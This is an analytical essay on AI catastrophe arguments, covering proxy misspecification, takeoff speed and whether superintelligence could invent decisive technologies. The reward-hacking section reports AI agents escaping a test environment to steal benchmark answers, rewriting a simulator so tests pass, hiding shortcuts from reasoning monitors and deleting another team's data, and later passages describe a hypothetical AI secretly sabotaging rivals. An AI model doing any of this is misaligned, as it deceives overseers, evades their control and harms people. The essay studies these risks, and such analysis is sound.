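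Even a small error in the proxy can lead an AI away from its real goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an AI passes through an intermediate state on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal brings a large reward, but the AI must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for being in the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever. A person who came to value money slightly for its own sake, and so never spent any, would be making the same mistake. This also supports premise 3, because human raters could easily reward an AI for acquiring resources and control.

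### Why the argument needs reach

How much damage a bad proxy does depends on how far the AI can push the world. Let *x* be the amount of change the AI makes, and suppose that the proxy and the true value are

*U* = *x* and *V* = *x* − *x*²/20.

The proxy includes the benefits but omits a side effect that grows with the square of *x*. True value peaks at 5 when *x* = 10, falls to zero at *x* = 20, and is negative beyond that.

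| Limit on *x* | Proxy *U* | True value *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 12 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | −400 |

If present technology caps *x* at 12, the AI raises *x* to 12 and people lose only 0.2 compared with the best possible outcome. If a new technology raises the cap to 100, the same AI with the same goal lowers true value to −400. Goodhart's law explains the direction of the harm, and premise 4, the invention step, explains its size. Critics' doubts are mostly about whether any new technology would extend an AI's reach that far.

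The example also shows why testing may not reveal the problem. For values of *x* spread evenly between 0 and 10, the correlation between *U* and *V* is about 0.97. An engineer who had seen only that range would have good evidence for concluding that the proxy was excellent.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes capability central to a much more general argument about goals that score only outcomes, not how the AI achieves them. The paper points out that random behaviour is fairly safe, since a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there. But a superintelligent robot pursuing a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve it, and very few arrangements of the world are good for people.

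Their main theorem concerns how much designers must tell an AI about human preferences to make it safe. The amount of information, in bits, is at least

*D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the chance that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for the outcome with the highest average. *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. (Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one whose probability of heads is the lowest acceptable value, and one whose probability of heads is roughly the value people get when the AI pursues an arbitrary goal.) The designers do not know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so they have to identify enough safe ones that at least one is likely to be. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, they need about a million. Marklund and colleagues think that specifying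 one outcome could take terabytes, which would make specifying a million infeasible.

The basic theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Human values are not independent in this way, since anyone who knows that poisoning one city's water is bad can infer that poisoning another's is bad too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the total would still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable or unachievable together. However, they still assume that the AI learns nothing from one cluster about another. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining how things could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is.

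One of their examples does not depend on a new invention. An electricity company has an AI maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages happen because the system shuts itself down when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The AI loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass, which makes a catastrophic blackout much more likely. It can do this because its job gives it access to the software. A blackout could kill many people without coming close to killing everyone, so this kind of access makes a disaster more plausible but does not lead to the extinction described in *AGI Ruin*.

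### Do AI systems really exploit their proxies?

AIs often score well by exploiting a flaw in the proxy used to measure success instead of doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. In a well-known case from 2016, an AI playing the boat-racing game Coast Runners earned a high score by going in circles instead of finishing the course.

Recent cases are more serious. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This is the kind of adversarial Goodhart that Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect from 2022 models. It also fits the fourth step in Kovarik and colleagues' argument, because the restriction was part of the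 world and the agents found a way around it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of its model, describes an accident that shows Goodhart's law working on a safety measure. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached this written reasoning by mistake. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the model had not become more honest. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

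*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of Google's safety report. The run was small and did not feed into any product. Signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common during training. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which is good evidence that the penalty suppressed them. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased cheating, which might have risen anyway. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) had described the same weakness a year and a half earlier, but Google's accident shows that pressure on the reasoning can make it worse.

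Some developers have greatly reduced cheating by their AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record run by the AI safety company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. As of early December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. The rate was 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

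Such a wide spread suggests that capable AI need not exploit proxies, since some of the most capable models do it least. Google's accident is a reason for caution, because a developer who trains against the visible signs of cheating may get cheating that is harder to see. Gray Swan helps reduce this risk by keeping its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

Low rates of cheating in one setting may not carry over to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. On a new problem, with no teammates' work in view, the rate was 70% for agents that had earlier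 seen a cheat succeed and 32% for those that had not. The instruction comes close to giving permission, so the 33% is probably higher than the rate would be without it. The comparisons between groups are more convincing, and suggest that agents learn to cheat from each other.

Telling an AI not to cheat only partly works. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity exercises and found that the strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, instructions made cheating more common in four of the models.

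All this is strong evidence for the first half of the argument, that AIs pursue proxies and that capable ones find loopholes their designers missed. It is much weaker evidence for the second half. Marklund and colleagues take the danger seriously, but they describe most known examples of reward hacking as benign and say that designers can typically fix a particular loophole once they know about it. The AIs that deleted files and stole test answers had a small *x*. Their behavior shows that the proxy differs from the goal, but not how much the two would differ at a hundred times the reach.

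### Bounded goals

An obvious way to avoid the extreme is to give the AI a goal it can finish. In the reach example, an AI that raises *U* to 10 and then stops gives people the best possible outcome, whatever technology it has. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents their version of the catastrophe.

Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that an AI can never be completely certain it has finished. If its goal is to make a million paperclips, it may keep using resources to recount them, because each recount slightly raises the probability that it has succeeded. This is a real problem for an AI whose only goal is to maximize that probability, but it matters much less for one that also tries to avoid effort or disruption.

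The bound also has to be low enough. In the example, an AI that stops at *U* = 100 does as much harm as one with no bound, and the engineer, who has seen only the range from 0 to 10, can't know that 100 is too high. Bounded goals still help, because a designer who asks for modest results is much more likely to get a survivable outcome than one who asks for as much as possible.

### Mild optimisation

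A related proposal keeps the goal but limits how hard the AI pursues it. *Embedded Agency* notes that ordinary ways of reaching a goal tend to stay within the range where the proxy works. Optimising too hard takes the AI outside that range. Developers already do something similar when they penalise an AI for straying from its original behaviour or stop its training early.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information designers can convey about human preferences, some proxy, optimised to some level, leaves people better off than having no AI. The proof assumes only that, among the policies that look equally good to an uninformed AI, some are in fact better than others. It shows that a suitable level of optimisation exists but not how to find it, and the improvement could be tiny.

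Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two other remedies. The first is to have the AI leave every unmentioned feature as it found it, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it covers whatever they currently care about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small steps then help, provided the AI does not waste resources. Companies and officials also work to imperfect targets, and people manage them in roughly this way. The second remedy seems a good answer for weaker systems, but it relies on the AI accepting the changes and moving slowly enough for people to make them, so anyone who accepts premises 1 and 3 will doubt that it works on a superintelligence.

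The main drawback of mild optimisation is that it makes an AI less useful. Marklund and colleagues point out that an outcome-based goal lets designers reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to do it themselves. Limits strong enough to rule out strange and dangerous plans may also rule out strange but brilliant ones. A company whose rivals accept fewer limits will also be under pressure to loosen its own.

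### Values learned from human text

The theorems assume that designers specify the AI's goal from scratch. Current language models, however, first learn to predict enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of information about what people want. Developers then train them to imitate examples of good answers. Marklund and colleagues' theorem does not cover imitation, because this training is based on the AI's actions rather than their outcomes. Developers use little reinforcement learning, which rewards the AI for the results of what it tries, until after these two stages.

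A team at Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that most of the safety-relevant traits of its Gemini models seem to come from the two earlier stages. The result surprised the team, which cautioned that it may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini. If it applies more widely, it is evidence against the idea that an AI's goals are whatever its reward happened to measure.

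Defenders of the argument can reply that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A superintelligence would certainly know that people want to live, just as the models that cheat in Gray Swan's tests have read a lot about honesty. If developers rely more on rewarding results to surpass human ability, the human text that models learn from may influence them less. InternetUA mentions an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. So rewarding an AI for one task can affect its character more broadly.

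The objection still weakens the claim that virtually any goal leads to extinction, because developers do not choose goals at random and human text gives them a much better starting point. How much better it has to be depends on the AI's reach. Suppose learning from people makes the side effect in the earlier example a hundred times smaller, so that *V* = *x* − *x*²/2000. At *x* = 100, true value is 95 instead of −400, but at *x* = 10,000 it is −40,000.

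## Could an AI's abilities grow that fast?

People have meant two different things by premise 1. One is that already impressive AI keeps improving quickly, perhaps at an accelerating rate. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 concerns this claim. The other, which the oldest versions of the story describe, is that a system nobody takes seriously becomes a superintelligence within days or weeks.

### Early positions

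In 2008 Yudkowsky argued about takeoff with the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights could build an AI that improved itself until it far surpassed the rest of the world. Hanson thought ability comes mostly from a large stock of tools and knowledge, which many groups build up and buy or copy from each other. He expected growth to speed up across the whole economy, so that no single project got far ahead.

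Later events give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. AI has needed enormous amounts of data and hardware, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, much as Hanson expected. But one kind of learning program now writes code, does mathematics and holds conversations, which looks more like Yudkowsky's general intelligence than a collection of specialised tools.

Christiano later defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, which people could check against economic statistics. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes quotes this definition in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At the usual 3% or so, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. It is slow in the sense that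 people would live through several years of extraordinary change before the most extreme year. However, the definition is based on economic output, which may lag well behind what AI can do in the laboratory.

### The feedback loop

A simple equation shows what an intelligence explosion requires. Let *S* be the level of AI software, and suppose the amount of hardware stays the same. AI does the research that improves AI, so the speed of improvement depends on *S* itself:

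d*S*/d*t* = *c*·*S*^(1+φ).

The constant *c* sets the starting pace. Dividing both sides by *S* gives a percentage growth rate of *c*·*S*^φ, which rises as *S* grows if φ is above zero and falls if φ is below zero. Better AI does more and better research, which raises φ, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last, which lowers φ.

Every doubling of *S* takes 2^(−φ) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the equation gives these results:

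| φ | Each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 times as long | 17 months | 20 months |
| 0 | equally long | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| −0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 5.6 years | 37 years |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. At φ = 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only about 20 months, and *S* would then be infinite. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop working before then, and nobody knows how far *S* would get. At φ = −0.5, AI still improves itself but progress slows down, so a feedback loop alone is not enough for an explosion.

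Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at the research organisation Forethought, divides the loop into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Sceptics mostly dispute the second step, because research also needs computing power.

### Would computing power hold it back?

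AI researchers find out what works by running experiments, which need chips. If the number of chips stays the same, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to use them. As the easy ideas run out, each new one also takes more experiments to find.

Davidson sets out a precise version of this objection in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). It borrows a standard formula that economists use for output made from two inputs:

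*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here *Y* is the pace of software progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is computing power, and all three equal 1 today. The parameter ρ describes how well labour and computing power can replace each other. When ρ is negative, neither can fully replace the other. In that case, if *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ approaches zero and the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ).

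Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, progress could never be more than about six times faster than today, no matter how many AIs worked on it or how clever they were. Economists' other estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit anywhere from about 2 to about 100 times today's pace.

Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its typical one.

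He also argues that research needs experiments rather than chips, and that more efficient software lets a company run more experiments on the same chips. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of close to full-size experiments that anyone can run has fallen over the past decade, yet progress did not slow down. This counts against the possible objection that only experiments of that size matter.

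One commenter on Davidson's post objected to the formula itself, using the example of a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher called Bob. With a ρ of about −0.4, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences could make Bob's company only a few times faster. Yet real AI companies, staffed by ordinary people, already work far faster than Bob would. This is a good reason not to trust the formula when it is extrapolated a long way, but it does not show that computing power never becomes a bottleneck.

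Davidson's own best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. The table shows how much faster progress would be, according to the formula, with more labour and the same chips:

| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
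| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |

The three columns are nearly the same at the beginning of an explosion but differ enormously later. If researchers find that AI has doubled the pace of progress, they can rule out the lowest ceilings, but they still won't know which column describes their situation.

### What METR measured

METR published three relevant studies in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR gives people and AI models the same large set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures difficulty by how long skilled people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025,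 and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks whose answers can be checked.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger varied METR's methods, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raises them by 28–47%. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could still change the doubling time.

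The equation gives steady doubling at φ = 0, however fast the doubling is. The trend would support an intelligence explosion only if the doubling time kept shrinking. The trend also covers work that a computer can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

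METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bears more directly on the feedback loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the assessment was designed. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

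METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change and found no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

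Outsiders can check little of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models began improving faster by a similar amount, but only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as they were before the first one, and they are not. Anthropic may have got the benefit of reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

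This fits the lower figure for all developers fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the industry's best scores began improving 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused the change. But METR, unlike nostalgebraist, saw internal data and interviewed staff. Anthropic's acceleration is more believable than any precise estimate of how much AI contributed to it.

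The third study, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), covers pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, and perplexity expresses the same thing on a different scale. The study uses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models, all tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

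There is a less dramatic explanation for what looks like an explosion. In *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research could have appeared in the models all at once. In that case, the steep part of the curve reflects delayed progress and should soon flatten out.

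Broader measures of capability do not show a comparable break either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between perplexity and capability measures, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A sevenfold acceleration in loss may therefore mean much less than a sevenfold acceleration in ability.

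### Can AI do the research by itself?

The equation assumes that AI does the research. At present, AI and people do it together, and the part that people do may be the hardest to replace. For example, when models designed tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Models also fall short in ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and no model met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

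These results are compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic. An AI that writes code and runs experiments could double the speed of a laboratory where people still choose the ideas. But the time people spend choosing would limit further gains, so for the laboratory to go much faster, AI would have to choose the ideas too.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that AI could be less than a year from improving itself without people, if present trends continue. The findings strongly persuaded Davidson that AI research will be automated sooner than he had thought, but only moderately that an intelligence explosion will follow. A twofold speed-up rules out the strictest views about how much computing power limits progress, but he had always thought it more plausible that this bottleneck would appear later. He adds that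 automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion, and that people are not ready for that.

### Superhuman at what?

A superintelligence would have to be good at many things besides AI research. Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce one. Reed thinks that AIs get good at whatever they can practise, and that they can get little practice at most valuable skills inside a data centre.

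For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of somebody doing the work. Programming is an exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. Reed compares learning other jobs from the internet to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says there is "no Github for closing a Series B" or for winning a knife fight. (GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a Series B is a round of investment in a young company.) Learning more efficiently from data would not solve this problem for an AI if the data did not exist.

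Reed argues that simulations would not solve the problem because the AI could not tell whether they were accurate. Citing Goodhart's law, he says that AIs doing research in a data centre would optimise their successors for test scores, and the scores would stop tracking real ability. On one popular coding test, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic marking accepts. Some information, such as what customers will pay for, does not exist until somebody tries to sell them something. So Reed expects broad superintelligence to require slow and expensive use of AI throughout the economy, which would give people warning.

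METR's tests of judgment support Reed to some extent, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are hard to mark. His argument is less convincing about an AI that learns on the job. A new employee can learn the work without a record of everything earlier employees did, and an AI could also learn quickly once it was in use. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, but this is more of a guess than the rest of his case. Companies already sell their models to enormous numbers of people, so they can collect some of the experience Reed describes from outside the data centre while AI research speeds up.

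If he is right, premise 1 could be true of programming but not of the skills the rest of the story depends on. An AI might be far better than any person at designing AIs but no better than a good graduate student at running a laboratory. Hacking is the worrying exception, because it is close to programming and a computer can check whether an attempt has worked.

### A leap from a different kind of AI

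Byrnes still expects something close to the oldest version of the story. He believes language models will never become superintelligent, but he expects somebody to discover another kind of AI that learns more like the brain does. He thinks it could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it has changed little since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that no one has found yet. He guesses that it could reach human level on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power that developers used to train language models in 2022.

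He also thinks getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, puts the figure in the millions. The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but they then struggle to get beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, like AlphaZero, so it would look useless for a long time. By the time it reached human level, it would already have the method it needed to go further.

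A sudden leap in an AI's abilities does not require a feedback loop in which AIs help improve AI. Bostrom described the speed of takeoff as the effort going into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think the effort will rise sharply as AIs join in. Byrnes instead thinks the difficulty will be low.

The obvious objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable breakthroughs rarely go unnoticed for years, but he gives examples that did, including wheels on suitcases. A better objection is that developers would use the easy advantages of computers, such as speed and copying, to make a half-working method useful early, which would spread out the progress. Byrnes answers that for progress to be that gradual, something would have to hold the method back for years after it started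 to look impressive, and he can't think what that would be.

The lack of known bottlenecks is weak evidence that an AI's abilities would grow that fast, because bottlenecks in a technology nobody has invented would be hard to foresee. The brain shows that very efficient learning is possible, but evolution took a very long time to refine it. The first program that works on the same principles could be far less efficient than the brain, and its developers would then need large data centres and years to improve it.

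METR's measurements provide almost no evidence about this possibility, because they cover only existing kinds of AI. They are more relevant to Byrnes's claim about the limits of language models. The longer these models keep improving, the more likely it is that they reach superintelligence first, or that very capable AI already exists when a different kind is developed. Byrnes does not think having capable AI already would help. Even if progress came in three or five steps, he expects at least one to be large enough for the newest AI to overpower everything before it.

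If he is right about the hardware, tens of thousands of groups could train such an AI, and monitoring the largest data centres would do little to stop them.

### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people will get only one real attempt at giving a superintelligence the right goals. Collier thinks their argument depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI's abilities jump suddenly. Having one attempt makes failure nearly certain, she argues, only if earlier AIs are too different to learn from. If AI improves steadily, even fairly quickly, people can practise on weaker systems. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and she points out that it has spent plenty of time there. After seeing an earlier version of her review, he told her that his arguments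 did not depend on a fast takeoff.

Harms defends him in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. The book's main claims are that superintelligence is possible, that nobody knows how to give it the right goals, and that almost any goal would lead it to seek power. None of these claims is about speed. The claim that people get only one attempt isn't about speed either. Harms compares that attempt to deflecting an asteroid. People might have built many spacecraft before, but if they miss this time, everyone dies. People would learn something from a weaker AI that tried to take over and failed, but they would not gain experience with one that could succeed.

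Harms also objects to treating steady progress as slow. With φ = 0.5, the equation gives a smooth curve, but AI takes 17 months to become 32 times better and only three more to become 32 times better again. Anyone who planned to learn from the weaker systems would have most of their time at the beginning, when those systems were least like the dangerous one.

In the comments on Harms's article, Collier accepted that she had overstated her claim about an intelligence explosion. She still maintains that the book's argument needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and the ones before it. She thinks there is a wide range of ability in which AIs outdo human experts but cannot take over the world, and that a lot depends on what people and other AIs do while AIs are in that range. Another commenter objected that Sable, the AI in the book, differs from earlier models only in degree. Collier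 asked why, in that case, lessons from the earlier models would not help to contain it.

Nobody in the discussion gave her a fully satisfying answer, but her question matters most for the book's claim that extinction is practically certain. She agrees that building a superintelligence would carry an unacceptable risk. Gradual progress does not remove that risk, because researchers could study weaker AIs for ten years and still fail.

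The scenario in *AGI Ruin* depends more on speed than the general argument does, because it requires that nobody else can counter the AI's invention. A fast takeoff would almost guarantee this. In a slow one, other companies and governments would have AIs nearly as good, and could use them to look for threats and prepare defences. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem in the Sable story by having the AI stay hidden and sabotage its rivals, so the story relies on secrecy instead of speed. But a slow takeoff would help an AI in one way, by giving companies years to build the robots and automated factories it needs before it can do without people.

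## Why do critics call the invention step magic?

An AI that improved itself very quickly would still have to turn its intelligence into a working technology. Premise 4 is that it could do this with little physical access to the world. Critics who call this magic may mean that supporters name the result but not the path to it, or that inventing things takes experiments, materials and time as well as thought. They may also mean that "it would be smart enough" can be used to defend any claim, or that a long chain of uncertain premises is improbable. Supporters have an answer to each complaint, but some answers are much better than others.

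### A result without a path

In *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, the writer Freddie deBoer objects that the scenario depends on one event, runaway AI, that nobody has given a good reason to expect. The same objection applies to the invention step. For example, Epoch AI quotes Cotra's view that superhuman AIs will probably have "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" a year or two after they take over research. The quoted passage does not list the problems the AIs would have to solve first.

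One reply is that nobody could be expected to know the path in advance. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the inventions of the next hundred years. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) makes the same point with a chimpanzee that climbs a tree and feels safe from people because it could never predict ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

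The chimpanzee may be right about what the person standing under the tree can do, even though it is wrong about humanity. However clever that person is, they cannot build a helicopter in an afternoon without metal, fuel and an engine. The example is therefore good evidence that a superintelligence would eventually do things people cannot foresee, but much weaker evidence about how soon it would do them or with what equipment. Premise 4 makes a claim about both.

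The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gives two reasons why even a correct argument might not describe the path to extinction. The first is that publishing detailed instructions for destroying the world would be dangerous, so he calls the vagueness "something to celebrate and preserve". The second is that any path a person can describe in full does not require superhuman intelligence. Nielsen adds that these obstacles would exist even if the fear were "total baloney". They are reasons for supporters not to describe a path, but they are not evidence that one exists.

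Living cells make a better reply, because they are remarkable machines that already exist. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers should be able to improve on them, because an engineer can make several changes at once and evolution has trouble doing so. If a useful feature needs five genes, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one organism in 100,000 will have all five. Odd designs therefore persist, such as the nerve that links a giraffe's brain to its throat, which runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and comes back up, covering fifteen feet.

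This is a strong answer to the claim that tiny self-copying machines are physically impossible, but it doesn't show how long an engineer would need to design a new kind. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows how far engineering can lag behind what is known to be possible. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, and he knew this was a safe estimate because DNA stores information even more densely. Yudkowsky and Soares rightly present this as a very good prediction, but they also mention that the storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card is nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube and holds about a fifty-seventh as much. Engineers had an example from nature and a correct calculation, and after more than sixty years they still haven't reached the density he calculated. A superintelligence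 might have needed far less time, but we can't tell from DNA how much less.

### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Suppose a project would take human scientists ten years, seven spent thinking and three in the laboratory. An AI that thinks 100 times faster finishes the thinking in less than a month. The laboratory work still takes three years, so the whole project goes only 3.3 times faster. If better planning also cuts the laboratory time tenfold, the project goes 27 times faster.

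| Laboratory time | Whole project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.1 years | 3.3 |
| Halved | 1.6 years | 6.4 |
| Cut tenfold | 4.4 months | 27 |
| Cut a hundredfold | 5 weeks | 100 |

When an AI thinks this fast, the project's length depends almost entirely on the laboratory work. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario allowed about a week for the invention. To finish this imaginary project in a week, even an AI that needed no time to think would have to cut the laboratory time by a factor of more than 150.

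Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could greatly reduce the laboratory time it needs. The If Anyone Builds It page about experiments compares software with space probes. Programmers test constantly because they lose almost nothing when a test fails. Engineers who build space probes can't do that, so they take great care to get each probe right, fit as many experiments into it as they can, and include general equipment for later ideas. An AI could plan its laboratory work the same way. For example, it could order one bacterium that makes all the drugs it wants to study, instead of ordering the drugs one by one.

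This is a fair comparison, and careful planning surely does reduce the number of experiments. But engineers need fewer expensive launches partly because they first run many cheaper tests of a probe's parts on the ground, often for years.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example is Einstein. Astronomers first tested general relativity on new data by photographing stars during a solar eclipse in 1919, more than three years after he completed the theory. Careful thinkers could judge the theory before then, because it already explained a feature of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a good enough reasoner can often find the answer in data that people already have.

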